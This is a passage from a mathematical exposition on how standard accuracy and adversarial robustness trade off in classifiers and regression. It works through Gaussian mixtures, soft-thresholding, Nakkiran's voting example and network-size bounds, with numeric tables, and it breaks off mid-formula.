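In the general version, positive inputs have mean μ, negative inputs have mean −μ, and both classes have the same covariance matrix Σ. The diagonal entries of Σ are the feature variances, and the other entries are the covariances between features. The Bayes classifier outputs the sign of w·x, where w = Σ⁻¹μ. Its accuracy depends only on the separation, √(μ·Σ⁻¹μ), which is the number of standard deviations between each class's mean score and zero.

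Dan, Wei and Ravikumar (2020), in *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification*, restate a theorem of Bhagoji and colleagues that gives the optimal robust classifier for any covariance matrix and any norm. The proof uses the fixed-shift argument from the last section, but the adversary now has to choose which vector v to subtract from positive inputs and add to negative ones. The best choice is the allowed shift v* that makes the separation of the shifted mixture smallest, and that mixture's Bayes classifier has weights

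w = Σ⁻¹(μ − v*).

The strongest attack on this rule is v*. If another allowed shift u were stronger, w·u would be larger than w·v*. But the square of the separation changes at the rate −2w·(u − v*) as the shift starts to move from v* towards u, so a small step towards u would reduce the separation, and v* would not be the shift that makes it smallest. Since v* is the strongest attack, no classifier, linear or not, has higher robust accuracy than this rule.

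When μ and Σ are unknown, Dan and colleagues estimate both from the training data and solve for the shift as before. The excess robust error then shrinks in proportion to the number of features divided by the number of samples. Schmidt and colleagues analysed a classifier that uses the average of the training inputs as its weights. It does not adjust for the attack or the covariance, so it may not approach the optimum.

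**The ℓ2 norm.** The strongest shift of length ε against a linear rule points along its weights, so v* = εw/‖w‖. Writing τ for ε/‖w‖ turns the formula above into Σw = μ − τw, which gives

w = (Σ + τI)⁻¹μ, with τ chosen so that τ‖w‖ = ε.

Here I is the identity matrix. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, 2026) proved that each radius below ‖μ‖ has exactly one such τ, because τ‖w‖ rises steadily from 0 towards ‖μ‖ as τ grows.

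If the features are independent, the weight of feature i is μᵢ/(σᵢ² + τ), where σᵢ² is its variance. These are the weights of the Bayes classifier for data in which every feature has extra noise of variance τ. The extra noise has little effect on the weight of a feature that was already noisy, but it greatly reduces the weight of a precise one. In the coin example with ε = 0.2, τ is about 0.056. This effectively raises the variance of the first measurement from 1 to 1.056 and that of the second from 0.01 to 0.066, so the second measurement's weight falls from 10 times the first's to 1.6 times. As ε approaches ‖μ‖, τ grows without limit, and the weights become proportional to the means regardless of the features' variances.

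Under the ℓ∞ norm, the strongest shift changes every feature that the rule uses by the full ε, against the sign of its weight. Mousavi Hosseini and colleagues write the robust weights as Σ⁻¹(μ − εz*), where each entry of z* lies between −1 and 1 and equals the sign of the corresponding weight if that weight is not zero.

For independent features, the adversary can treat each one separately. The squared separation is the sum of (μᵢ − vᵢ)²/σᵢ², so the adversary moves each mean as far towards zero as ε allows, as with equal variances. The weight is therefore

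(|μᵢ| − ε)/σᵢ², with the sign of μᵢ, if |μᵢ| > ε, and 0 otherwise.

Statisticians call this operation on the means soft-thresholding. In the coin example, it turns the means 2 and 0.2 into 1.8 and 0, so the most robust rule uses only the first measurement. Unlike the ℓ2 formula, soft-thresholding can remove a useful feature entirely.

The table compares the three rules on the coin example, against both kinds of adversary at ε = 0.2.

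| Rule | Weight of second measurement relative to first | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 | Robust accuracy, ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes classifier | 10 | 99.8% | 92.0% | 89.8% |
| Most robust under ℓ2 | 1.6 | 98.9% | 97.2% | 96.2% |
| Most robust under ℓ∞ | 0 | 97.7% | 96.4% | 96.4% |

The middle rule is a good choice even against the ℓ∞ adversary. It is 0.2 points less robust than the best rule for that adversary but 1.2 points more accurate on unmodified coins.

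### Correlated features

When the noise in different features is correlated, the most robust rule under ℓ∞ may ignore a feature even if its mean is above ε. Suppose two features have variance 1, a noise correlation of 0.8, and means of 1 and 0.5. The Bayes weights are then 1.67 and −0.83. The second weight is negative, even though the second feature has a positive mean for positive inputs, because the classifier uses that feature to subtract noise that the two share.

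With ε = 0.1, the adversary's best response is to lower the first feature of a positive input and raise the second, which makes the second feature look even more typical of a positive. With ε = 0.2, it can move the means to 0.8 and 0.64. The second mean is then exactly 0.8 times the first, so the second feature adds no information about the label to what the first provides. The most robust rule drops the second feature once ε reaches 1/6, even though that feature's mean is three times this radius.

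At ε = 0.2, the Bayes classifier has 86.8% standard accuracy and 74.9% robust accuracy, while the rule that uses only the first feature has 84.1% and 78.8%.

### When the two rules coincide

The most robust linear rule is unique up to positive scaling of its weights, as long as ε is small enough that the adversary cannot make the classes identical. Any classifier with the lowest standard error agrees with the Bayes classifier except on a set of probability zero. One classifier can therefore maximize both standard and robust accuracy only if the Bayes weights and the robust weights point in the same direction.

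Under an ℓ2 limit, Kumano's Theorem E.1 gives the condition for this loss of accuracy in a simplified transformer like the one in the earlier work with Kera and Yamasaki. With unlimited data, adversarial training gives this network exactly the weights (Σ + τI)⁻¹μ. The network then has a higher standard error than the Bayes classifier unless ε is zero or μ lies in a single eigenspace of Σ. An eigenspace is a set of directions that all have the same variance and whose noise is uncorrelated with the noise in every direction perpendicular to the set. Adding τ to the variances divides the Bayes weight in each eigenspace by 1 + τ/λ, where λ is the variance there. If μ has components in two eigenspaces, these factors differ and the direction of the weights changes.

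For independent features, the condition means that every feature with a nonzero mean has the same variance. The means can differ by any amount.

The condition for ℓ∞, Theorem 5 of Mousavi Hosseini and colleagues, is nearly the reverse. Some constant c of at least ε must exist such that

- every feature with a nonzero Bayes weight has a mean of size c, with the same sign as its weight, and
- every feature with a Bayes weight of zero has a mean of size at most c.

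For independent features, this means that all nonzero means have the same size, while the variances can differ by any amount. The table applies both conditions to three pairs of independent features.

| Means | Variances | Conflict under ℓ2? | Conflict under ℓ∞? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 0.2 | 1 and 1 | no | yes |
| 1 and 1 | 1 and 0.01 | yes | no |
| 2 and 0.2 | 1 and 0.01 | yes | yes |

In the second row, an ℓ∞ limit of 0.5 halves both means. The weights change from 1 and 100 to 0.5 and 50, which leaves the classification rule unchanged.

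The requirement on features with a Bayes weight of zero matters only when features are correlated. Suppose the second feature is a copy of the first at twice the scale, with added noise. The Bayes classifier ignores the copy because it adds no information beyond the first feature. But a shift of ε is half as large relative to the copy's mean as it is relative to the first feature's mean, so the copy becomes useful under attack and the most robust classifier gives it some weight.

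Mousavi Hosseini and colleagues found the same requirement of equal means in a simpler problem that does not assume normal distributions. They train a linear classifier to maximise its average score y(w·x), with a limit on the size of the weights. If the limit is on the Euclidean length of w, standard and adversarial training agree only when all nonzero means have the same size and that size is at least ε. If the limit is on the sum of the absolute weights, both kinds of training put all the weight on the feature with the largest mean, and they agree whenever that mean is at least ε.

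They consider the symmetry that the ℓ∞ condition requires "unimaginable to hold in practice", and the ℓ2 condition is about as demanding. But violating a condition proves only that some conflict exists, and the conflict can be small. In the first row of the table, the most robust rule against an ℓ∞ adversary with ε = 0.2 drops the second feature, which lowers standard accuracy by less than 0.1 points. In the coin example, the loss is also about 0.1 points when ε is 0.1.

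One of Kumano's test distributions has a much larger conflict between standard and robust accuracy. It has ten informative features with means from 0.1 to 1.0. The features with smaller means are far less noisy, so the Bayes weight of the feature with the smallest mean is 100 times that of the feature with the largest. Another 90 features have mean zero, and the features are rotated at random in each task. The ℓ2 radius is 0.8. From the formulas, the Bayes classifier has 99.3% standard accuracy but only 5.4% robust accuracy, while the most robust rule has 94.3% standard accuracy and 77.8% robust accuracy.

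Kumano's transformers, given 1,000 labelled examples per task, came close to the second pair of figures after adversarial training, with 94.0% standard accuracy and 77.6% robust accuracy. After ordinary training, their standard accuracy was 98.4%, and their robust accuracy averaged 45.1% but varied widely between runs. The ordinarily trained transformers had not quite learned the Bayes classifier, whose extreme weights make it so fragile.

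### The many weak features as one precise feature

The second measurement in the coin example behaves like the weak coordinates of Tsipras and colleagues. The average of 100 independent coordinates with mean 0.2 and variance 1 has mean 0.2 and variance 0.01, the same as the second measurement. An ℓ∞ adversary who shifts every coordinate by 0.2 also shifts the average by 0.2, so the two problems are equivalent under an ℓ∞ limit. A single feature is therefore enough to create a conflict if its mean is small compared with ε and its noise is smaller still.

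Under an ℓ2 limit, where small changes to many coordinates add up, the 100 coordinates are no longer equivalent to a single precise measurement. Moving their average by 0.2 takes a change of length 2, ten times as much as moving the single measurement by the same amount. All the coordinates have variance 1, so the ℓ2 condition holds and standard and robust accuracy do not conflict at any radius. With ε = 0.2, the Bayes classifier for the 100 coordinates and the first measurement has 99.6% robust accuracy, compared with 92.0% when the single precise measurement replaces the 100 coordinates.

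Soft-thresholding also gives the cutoff at ε = η in Tao and colleagues' version of the many-weak-features model, where every coordinate is normally distributed. Dobriban and colleagues note that their soft-thresholding result agrees with Tsipras and colleagues that a robust classifier does not use the non-robust features.

An example by Dan and colleagues shows that two distributions with the same optimal standard accuracy can differ greatly in optimal robust accuracy. Both distributions have d independent features of variance 1, and the ℓ∞ radius is 6/√d. In the first, every feature has mean 6/√d. In the second, a single feature has mean 6 and the rest have mean zero. The Bayes classifier errs on about one input in a billion in both. Under attack, no classifier exceeds 50% accuracy on the first distribution, while the best classifier for the second remains almost perfect when d is large.

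The Bayes classifier is also the most robust classifier for both distributions, so standard accuracy and robustness do not conflict in either. The first distribution has only fragile features, and the second has only a robust one.

### Classes with different variances

So far, the two classes have had the same covariance matrix, which makes the best boundary flat. If one class is more spread out, the boundary changes shape, and robust and standard accuracy can conflict even with a single feature and equally common classes. Pydi and Jog derived the optimal robust classifiers for two normal distributions on a line by finding the best way to pair positive inputs with negative inputs at most 2ε away, as in the pairing theorem discussed with the alternating intervals.

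Suppose both classes have mean zero, negatives have standard deviation 1, and positives have standard deviation 3. The two densities are equal at −1.57 and 1.57, so the Bayes classifier predicts "negative" between these points and "positive" outside them. Frank gives such mixtures as a case in which the optimal standard and robust classifiers can differ substantially.

With ε = 0.5, the right-hand boundary no longer satisfies Frank's equation, because negatives at 1.07 are about twice as common as positives at 2.07. The best boundary therefore moves out to 2.24, where positives at 2.74 are as common as negatives at 1.74.

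| ε | Boundaries of the most robust rule | Its standard accuracy | Its robust accuracy | Robust accuracy of the Bayes classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ±1.57 | 74.2% | 74.2% | 74.2% |
| 0.5 | ±2.24 | 71.5% | 64.0% | 60.3% |
| 1 | ±2.99 | 65.8% | 56.8% | 41.2% |

At ε = 1, the Bayes classifier has lower robust accuracy than a rule that always predicts the same class. The most robust rule at this ε has standard accuracy more than eight points lower than the Bayes classifier's.

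Pairing positives with negatives shows that no rule has a lower robust error at ε = 0.5 than the one with boundaries at ±2.24. On the right-hand side, each positive between 1 and 2.74 pairs with a negative one unit closer to zero. Enough negatives remain near zero to pair each positive between 0 and 1 with one at the same position. Each negative beyond 1.74 pairs with a positive one unit further out. Together with the same pairs on the left-hand side, these cover 72.1% of the probability. Any rule's robust error is therefore at least half of that, 36.0%, which is the error of the rule with boundaries at ±2.24.

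The outward movement raises accuracy on the negatives, the more concentrated class, and lowers it on the positives. At ε = 0.5, the most robust rule correctly classifies 97.5% of unmodified negatives and 45.5% of unmodified positives, compared with 88.4% and 60.0% for the Bayes classifier. The classes are equally common, so this imbalance comes entirely from their different spreads.

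## How much standard accuracy is lost

In the examples so far, choosing the most robust rule lowers standard accuracy by 0.001 to 50 percentage points. The loss depends on how far robustness moves the decision boundary and how sharply the label probabilities change there.

### Why a small move costs almost nothing

If 51% of the coins at some weight are genuine, rejecting them causes only 2 more errors per 100 coins than accepting them. In general, if η(x) is the probability that the label is positive given x, disagreeing with the Bayes classifier at x costs |2η(x) − 1|. Zhang and colleagues, in their 2026 paper on nonparametric classification, start from this formula:

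SE(f) − SE(Bayes) = average of |2η(x) − 1| over all inputs, counting 0 wherever f agrees with the Bayes classifier.

If η(x) varies smoothly, it equals 1/2 on the Bayes boundary, so changing the classifier's answer there loses no accuracy. Away from the boundary, the loss per changed answer grows in proportion to the distance. Moving the boundary by a distance s changes the answer for a share of inputs proportional to s, with an average loss proportional to s, so the total loss is proportional to s². If robustness moves the boundary by at most a constant times ε, standard accuracy falls by at most a constant times ε².

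The mixture that Dobriban and colleagues use, with means at −1 and 1 and 20% positives, follows this pattern:

| ε | Threshold of the most robust rule | Standard accuracy lost (points) | Robust accuracy gained (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.73 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 0.1 | 0.77 | 0.044 | 0.044 |
| 0.2 | 0.87 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 1.39 | 2.5 | 2.2 |

Both columns compare the most robust rule with the Bayes classifier, whose threshold is 0.69. The gain in robust accuracy is as small as the loss in standard accuracy, because robust error is also flat around its minimum. At ε = 0.05, the Bayes classifier's robust accuracy is within 0.01 points of the best possible. Most of the error the adversary adds at this radius is unavoidable, since even the most robust rule has a robust error about 0.8 points above the Bayes classifier's standard error.

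The argument fails if η(x) jumps at the boundary. Frank proved a bound that covers this case. If the Bayes classifier and the most robust rule both answer "positive" on M intervals, no boundary moves by more than ε, and neither density exceeds K, then the loss is at most 4εMK, which is proportional to ε rather than ε².

In one of Frank's examples, negatives fill the interval from −0.25 to 0.25, and positives fill the rest of the range from −1 to 1 three times as densely. The Bayes classifier makes no mistakes on unmodified inputs. For ε up to 0.25, a classifier with the lowest possible robust error shrinks the negative interval by ε at each end, which misclassifies a share 2ε/5 of all inputs. At ε = 0.05, it loses 2 percentage points of standard accuracy compared with the Bayes classifier, but its robust error is 4% instead of 8%.

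The ε² pattern can also end abruptly at a larger radius, when a quite different rule becomes the most robust. In Frank's example with two sloping densities, the loss jumps from about 0.1 percentage points to 11 as ε passes 0.22.

### A bound for equally common Gaussian classes

Mousavi Hosseini and colleagues proved bounds of order ε² on the loss for two equally common Gaussian classes with the same covariance matrix Σ, under an ℓ∞ adversary. Their Theorem 6 uses the Bayes weights w = Σ⁻¹μ and the separation S = √(μ·Σ⁻¹μ). It also needs a constant,

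C = z·Σ⁻¹z − (‖w‖₁/S)²,

where z lists the signs of the Bayes weights and ‖w‖₁ is the sum of their absolute values. The theorem states that

standard accuracy lost ≤ 2Cε² × e^(−S²/8) / (√(2π) × S),

provided that ε is at most S²/(2‖w‖₁) and at most S/(2√C). The first condition means that the attack lowers the Bayes classifier's average score by no more than half. If the features are also independent and every mean is at least ε in size, there is a matching lower bound,

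standard accuracy lost ≥ Cε² × e^(−S²/2) / (3√(2π) × S).

For independent features that all carry information, C is zero exactly when their means have the same size, which is also the condition for robust and standard accuracy not to conflict under ℓ∞. Because of the exponential factors, the loss of standard accuracy shrinks quickly toward zero as the classes move apart.

In the coin machine example with two measurements, S is 2.83 and C is 40.5. At ε = 0.1, the true loss is 0.11 points, the lower bound is 0.035 points, and the upper bound is 4.2 points. A sharper upper bound in the same theorem is 0.32 points.

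### How far the boundary can move for other distributions

For distributions that are not Gaussian, the theorem by Morris and colleagues limits how far the boundary moves, to order ε if the Bayes boundary is smooth and order √ε if it has corners. It holds for an adversary limited in any norm and places no restriction on the type of classifier, but it has several conditions:

- The density of each class is continuous, and near the Bayes boundary it changes at a bounded rate.
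- Every point has a positive density of at least one class, so there are no gaps in the data.
- The difference between the two densities grows at least in proportion to the distance from the Bayes boundary.
- For the √ε bound, the boundary must be Lipschitz, which allows corners but not infinitely sharp spikes. For the ε bound under ℓ2, its direction must also change at a bounded rate. Other norms have their own version of this requirement, and some norms, such as ℓ∞, allow certain polygons.

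The bounds apply within any bounded region of the input space. Their constants depend on that region, the densities, the norm and the number of dimensions.

The order-ε bound comes from a multidimensional version of Frank's equation, which includes factors for the boundary's curvature. The densities change by order ε over a distance ε. At the point on the robust boundary furthest from the Bayes boundary, the curvature factors can favour moving further away by at most order ε. The two densities therefore differ by at most order ε there, so by the third condition the point is within order ε of the Bayes boundary.

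At a corner, the robust rule can shorten its boundary by rounding off the tip. In two dimensions, rounding at scale r shortens the boundary by order r, which lowers the boundary error by order εr. It also misclassifies an area of order r² where the densities differ by order r, which raises the standard error by order r³. The two effects balance when r is of order √ε.

If the two classifiers disagree only in a strip of width order ε, where the densities differ by order ε, then the loss of accuracy there is of order ε². The same reasoning gives a bound of order ε for a strip of width √ε. The loss from the rounded corner itself is smaller, about r³, or ε^1.5.

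*Uniform Convergence of Adversarially Robust Classifiers* (Morris, 2024) showed earlier that the most robust classifier approaches the Bayes classifier as ε shrinks to zero. According to Morris and colleagues, the best previous rate was of order ε^(1/(d+2)) in d dimensions. For 784 pixels and ε = 0.01, that is 0.99, which is nearly uninformative, compared with 0.1 for √ε.

The same bounds hold with high probability for a classifier that minimises robust error on a finite sample, but in d dimensions the sample size must grow at least as fast as (1/ε)^(1.5d), ignoring logarithmic factors. With ε = 0.1, this is about 1,000 examples in two dimensions and more than 10^1000 for images with 784 pixels.

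### Why some constructions lose far more

These small losses are consistent with the severe conflicts in the earlier constructions, because in those constructions the distribution and the constants in the bounds change with ε or the number of coordinates.

The version of the many-weak-features model in which every coordinate is normally distributed illustrates this. Suppose the reliable coordinate has mean 1, each of the d weak coordinates has mean 3/√d, and all variances are 1. The Bayes classifier is right for 99.92% of inputs whatever d is. But C works out as (√d − 3)²/10, so it grows almost in proportion to d. The table keeps the radius at 0.01 and adds coordinates:

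| Weak coordinates d | Mean of each | C | Standard accuracy lost at ε = 0.01 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 0.1 | 73 | 0.0004 |
| 10,000 | 0.03 | 941 | 0.008 |
| 40,000 | 0.015 | 3,881 | 0.15 |
| 90,000 | 0.01 | 8,821 | 15.8 |

Within each row, the loss still shrinks like ε² as the radius ε goes to zero. But the range of radii in which Theorem 6 applies shrinks like 1/√d, and the last two rows are outside it. For 90,000 weak coordinates, the theorem stops applying at about ε = 0.006, and at ε = 0.02 the Bayes classifier has a robust accuracy of 0.6%.

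In the alternating-interval example, the intervals are as wide as the radius ε, so shrinking ε also changes the distribution. If the intervals keep a fixed width, the conflict disappears once ε is at most a quarter of that width.

Zhang and colleagues analysed the worst distribution for each radius, with limits on how quickly η(x) can change and how many inputs can have η(x) close to 1/2. When η(x) changes at most in proportion to distance, and the share of inputs with η(x) within t of 1/2 is at most of order √t, the hardest distribution they construct has intervals about √ε wide on which η(x) crosses 1/2. A classifier that ignores the crossing in one of these intervals loses standard accuracy of order ε, while one that follows it makes a strip of inputs about ε wide vulnerable to attack.

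About ε^(−1/4) such intervals fit within the limits, so the total loss of standard accuracy is of order ε^(3/4). At ε = 0.01, that is about 0.03, ignoring constants, while ε² is 0.0001.

They also derived the trade-off curve for this case. A classifier whose standard error is always within order ε^1.5 of the Bayes classifier's can have a robust error of order ε^0.5 above the Bayes classifier's standard error. Allowing its standard error to be up to order ε^0.75 higher reduces the excess robust error to order ε^0.75 as well. At ε = 0.01, these excess robust errors are 0.1 and 0.03, again ignoring constants. In a simulation with 3,000 training examples, as the allowed loss of standard accuracy increased, the excess robust error stayed nearly constant at first, then fell, then levelled off, as the theory predicts.

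With limited data, the penalty can be small. One example has a single input coordinate and a perturbation radius that shrinks as 1/√n for n training points. In this case, requiring the best rate for standard error multiplies the excess robust error by about n^(1/24), which is a factor of 1.8 for a million training points, up to constants.

### Resisting most perturbations instead of all

Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, relax the definition of robust error. They count an input as an error only if more than a fraction ρ of perturbations drawn uniformly at random from those allowed cause a wrong answer.

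For two Gaussian classes and an ℓ2 limit of ε, they proved that the best linear rule under this definition is the optimal robust classifier for a radius v no larger than ε. Here v is the distance from the centre of a ball of radius ε at which a flat cut removes a share ρ of the ball's volume. If ρ is zero, v equals ε. For any fixed ρ between zero and one half, v shrinks in proportion to ε/√d as the number of dimensions d grows, because a random perturbation then becomes almost perpendicular to the direction that separates the classes.

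The table applies this to the mixture with 20% positives, with ε = 0.5 and ρ = 1%:

| Coordinates d | Equivalent radius v | Lowest error when 1% of perturbations may succeed | Standard accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 | 18.5% | 2.3 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 16.2% | 0.7 |
| 784 | 0.04 | 11.8% | 0.007 |

The Bayes classifier's standard error is 11.2%, and the lowest robust error against the worst perturbation is 18.6% for any number of coordinates d. Robey and colleagues report the gap between the lowest error under their definition and the Bayes classifier's standard error. This gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√d for every ρ above zero but stays constant at ρ = 0. The conflict between standard and robust accuracy does not fully explain the gap, which at ρ = 0 is positive even for equally common classes, where the same classifier maximizes both accuracies.

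The result depends on the perturbations being random. Robey and colleagues tested a training method based on their definition on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. The resulting model had 93.8% standard accuracy, compared with 84.4% for standard adversarial training. It also resisted at least 99% of random perturbations on 88.6% of images, compared with 82.3% for adversarial training. Against an attack that searches for the worst perturbation, its accuracy was 0.7%, compared with 47.1% for the adversarially trained model.

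## Conflicts that exist only for linear or simple classifiers

Theorem 2.1 of Tsipras and colleagues limits every classifier. Other theorems limit only one family of classifiers, such as linear rules or neural networks below a certain size. Such a family may contain no classifier that achieves both the lowest standard error and the lowest robust error, even though a classifier outside it does. Enlarging the family to include that classifier removes the conflict. This cannot remove a conflict at the population level.

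### A vote that linear rules cannot protect

In *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, Nakkiran (2019) assumes that robust classifiers exist, since people seem to classify images robustly, and asks why training fails to find them. One possible answer is that they have to be more complex than the classifiers people train. In Nakkiran's first example, the label is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each of n coordinates independently equals the label with probability 0.51 and its opposite with probability 0.49.

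The Bayes classifier is a majority vote, which is a linear rule because it outputs the sign of the sum of the coordinates. With 10,001 coordinates, it is right 97.7% of the time, and random changes of up to 0.1 to each coordinate barely affect it. But an adversary who shifts every coordinate by 0.1 against the label moves the sum by 1,000. The sum is typically only about 200 on the correct side, with a standard deviation of 100, so the vote then fails on practically every input.

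A linear rule can become more robust by counting fewer coordinates:

| Rule | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy at ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| One coordinate | 51.0% | 51.0% |
| Vote of 9 | 52.5% | 52.5% |
| Vote of 25 | 54.0% | 38.3% |
| Vote of 101 | 58.0% | 21% |
| Vote of 1,001 | 73.7% | 0.6% |
| Vote of all 10,001 | 97.7% | 0.0% |
| Round each coordinate, then vote of all 10,001 | 97.7% | 97.7% |

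The vote of nine loses no accuracy under attack because even the narrowest majority, five to four, gives a sum of 1, and the adversary can reduce that sum by only 0.9.

The last rule, which is not linear, rounds every coordinate to the nearer of +1 and −1 before it counts. Unmodified coordinates are always exactly +1 or −1, so no change smaller than 1 can affect the rounding. This rule has the lowest possible standard error, and its robust error equals its standard error for every ε below 1. Standard and robust accuracy therefore do not conflict at the population level.

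For any choice of weights, the strongest ℓ∞ attack lowers a linear rule's score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Measured in the direction of the label, the score divided by that sum is a weighted average that is never below −1 and has a mean of at most 0.02. The rule classifies an attacked input correctly only if this average exceeds ε. By Markov's inequality, that happens for at most a share 1.02/(1 + ε) of inputs, which is 68% at ε = 0.5.

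Nakkiran also proved a trade-off between the two errors, for linear rules whose weights are all 0 or 1:

RE(f) + SE(f)^γ ≥ 1, with γ = (ε − 0.02)² / (2 ln(1/0.49)).

(The paper has 0.01 in place of 0.02, but the average of a coordinate times the label is 0.51 − 0.49 = 0.02. The theorem needs ε to be above this value.)

For a vote of k coordinates, the proof shows that the robust accuracy is at most e^(−(ε − 0.02)²k/2). The standard error is at least 0.49^k, the probability that all k coordinates are wrong. Both bounds shrink exponentially in k, so the robust accuracy is at most a fixed power of the standard error, and the robust error must go to 100% as the standard error goes to zero.

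The bound is very loose, because a vote fails whenever half its coordinates are wrong, which is far more likely than all of them being wrong. At ε = 0.5, γ is 0.16, and for the vote with 2.3% standard error the bound guarantees only that the robust error is at least 46%. The true figure is practically 100%. Morris and colleagues quote the inequality for linear classifiers in general, but Nakkiran's proof covers only weights of 0 and 1.

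### Robust classifiers that are too large to build

In Nakkiran's second example, a robust classifier must be much more complex than a fragile one, whereas in the first it needs only the simple extra step of rounding. Each input contains a string z of n random bits, and the label is g(z), where g is a function that no fast algorithm can compute more accurately than by guessing. One extra coordinate reveals the label, because it is ε if g(z) = 1 and 0 otherwise.

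A classifier that reads only the extra coordinate has zero standard error. The adversary can set that coordinate to ε/2 for every input, and then the classifier must compute g(z) from the bits. If ε is below 1/2, rounding recovers the bits under attack, so a classifier that rounds them and computes g has zero robust error. But if g is a random function of 100 bits, that classifier in effect needs a table with about 10^30 entries, and any much faster classifier has a robust error of almost 50%.

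Nakkiran concedes that such a distribution is unlikely to occur in nature and suggests that g could instead be a function that is hard only for neural networks of a given size.

*Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2022) proves a result for such networks using inputs that lie on a grid in all coordinates but the last. The last coordinate is slightly above 1/2 for positive inputs and slightly below it for negative ones, so a linear rule classifies every input correctly. The adversary can move the last coordinate to 1/2, and then only the position on the grid identifies the label.

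The grid points are at least 2ε apart and the adversary's radius is less than ε, so a perfectly robust classifier exists. However, the labels on the grid can follow any pattern, and a network's number of parameters limits how many patterns it can produce. Li and colleagues proved that for some pattern, every network with fewer than about (1/2ε)^((d−1)/6) parameters has a robust error above a fixed constant. With 784 coordinates and ε = 0.05, this threshold is more than 10^130 parameters, ignoring constants.

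Fitting a finite training set robustly is much easier. For N well-separated examples with d coordinates each, N × d parameters are enough, up to logarithmic factors. Li and colleagues therefore conjecture that robust accuracy drops on new inputs because practical networks are not expressive enough, not because training algorithms are poor. They also prove that if the data lie on a k-dimensional surface, the network size needed for robust accuracy on new inputs is exponential in roughly k instead of d.

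Fitting a training set robustly takes more parameters than fitting it ordinarily. *The Cost of Robustness* (2025) shows that the gap becomes large as the perturbation radius grows relative to the distance between the classes. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) proves that when labels are noisy and the classifier family is too small, any classifier in the family that fits the training data to below the noise level is unstable.

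### Linear regression

Javanmard and colleagues studied models that predict a number y from an input x. They too calculated the trade-off only for linear models, but in their setting the conflict also exists for nonlinear ones.

In their setting, the coordinates of x are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, and y equals θ₀·x plus noise of variance σ². All the randomness is Gaussian. A linear model predicts θ·x, and its standard risk is its average squared error:

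SR(θ) = σ² + ‖θ − θ₀‖².

Suppose the adversary can change x by an ℓ2 distance of up to ε. The best attack moves x along θ, in whichever direction makes the existing error larger, so the size of every error grows by ε‖θ‖. Squaring the larger errors and averaging them gives the adversarial risk:

AR(θ) = SR(θ) + 2√(2/π) × ε‖θ‖ × √SR(θ) + ε²‖θ‖².

(The paper divides both risks by the number of coordinates.) The last two terms penalize the size of the coefficient vector. The standard risk is lowest at θ = θ₀, so shrinking θ slightly from there barely raises it, but the penalty falls in proportion to the shrinkage. The adversarial risk is therefore lowest at a vector shorter than θ₀ for every ε above zero, however much data is available.

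Take a single coordinate with θ₀ = 1, σ = 1 and ε = 0.5:

| Coefficient θ | Standard risk | Adversarial risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest standard risk) | 1.00 | 2.05 |
| 0.8 | 1.04 | 1.85 |
| 0.517 (lowest adversarial risk) | 1.23 | 1.76 |
| 0 (always predicts 0) | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The model with the lowest standard risk does worse under attack than one that ignores the input. At ε = 0.1 the conflict is much smaller. The best coefficient under attack is about 0.917, and using it raises the standard risk by less than 1%. When ε is 0.89 or more, the best linear model under attack always predicts 0. *Adversarially Robust Estimate and Risk Analysis in Linear Regression* (2020) likewise finds that the standard risk of the most robust linear model rises with the attack radius until it equals the model's risk under attack.

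Javanmard and colleagues proved that, in linear regression with several coordinates, the best weight vector under attack points in the same direction as θ₀ but is shorter. Shortening θ doesn't change the answers of a classifier that predicts the sign of θ·x. This is why robustness and standard accuracy don't conflict for two equally common Gaussian classes with equal variances under an ℓ2 limit, but do conflict for regression on equally simple data.

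Nonlinear predictors might have lower adversarial risk than any in the table, but they cannot remove the conflict. The predictor θ₀·x has the lowest standard risk of all predictors, linear or not, and any other predictor that matches it differs only on a set of inputs with probability zero. The adversarial risk of θ₀·x is 2.05, and the table contains a predictor with lower adversarial risk.

With a different distribution of x, the conflict would disappear once nonlinear models are allowed. Suppose x is always +1 or −1, and y is still x plus noise. The linear model with coefficient 1 again has a risk of 1.00 without the attack and 2.05 with it. Lowering the coefficient to 0.5 changes these risks to 1.25 and 1.76, so the conflict remains among linear models. But a step function that predicts the sign of x has a risk of 1.00 with or without the attack, because changing x by 0.5 never changes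 its sign.

*Overparameterized Linear Regression under Adversarial Attacks* (2022) extends the penalty to nonlinear predictors by replacing ‖θ‖ with the Lipschitz constant, the most a prediction can change per unit of change in the input. The result is only an upper bound on the adversarial risk, and it can be very loose. The step function jumps at zero, so its Lipschitz constant is infinite. It still incurs no penalty because no inputs lie near zero, which would not be true if the inputs were normally distributed.

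Mehrabi and colleagues also tested wider models on inputs spread evenly over a sphere, with no gaps. They fitted a quadratic function of ten variables using two-layer networks with a random, fixed first layer. Their adversary slightly shifts the whole data distribution. As the width grew from 250 to 1,000 units, standard and adversarial risk both fell, but the trade-off between them did not shrink.

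### How to tell the two kinds of conflict apart

For two equally common classes, one way to test whether a conflict applies to all classifiers is the pairing theorem, which gives the lowest possible robust error by pairing oppositely labelled inputs at most 2ε apart. In Nakkiran's voting example, any two different inputs differ by 2 in at least one coordinate. If ε is below 1, only identical inputs can pair, as without an adversary, so the lowest robust error equals the lowest standard error.

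If the minimum robust error equals the minimum standard error, there is no population-level conflict, because the standard error of the optimal robust classifier cannot exceed its robust error. The two minimums can also differ without a conflict. When the classes alternate over intervals ten times as wide as ε, the minimum robust error is 20% and the minimum standard error is 0%, and one classifier achieves both.

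A classifier that is more robust than the Bayes classifier proves a population-level conflict only if it is more robust than every classifier with the lowest standard error. In the voting example, the rounded vote is far more robust than the plain vote, but both give the same answers on unmodified inputs, so there is no conflict.

Enlarging a family adds classifiers and removes none, so its Pareto frontier can only improve or stay where it is. For the voting example, a neural network with one hidden layer is enough. It can replace each coordinate x with

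max(0, 2x + 1) − max(0, 2x − 1) − 1,

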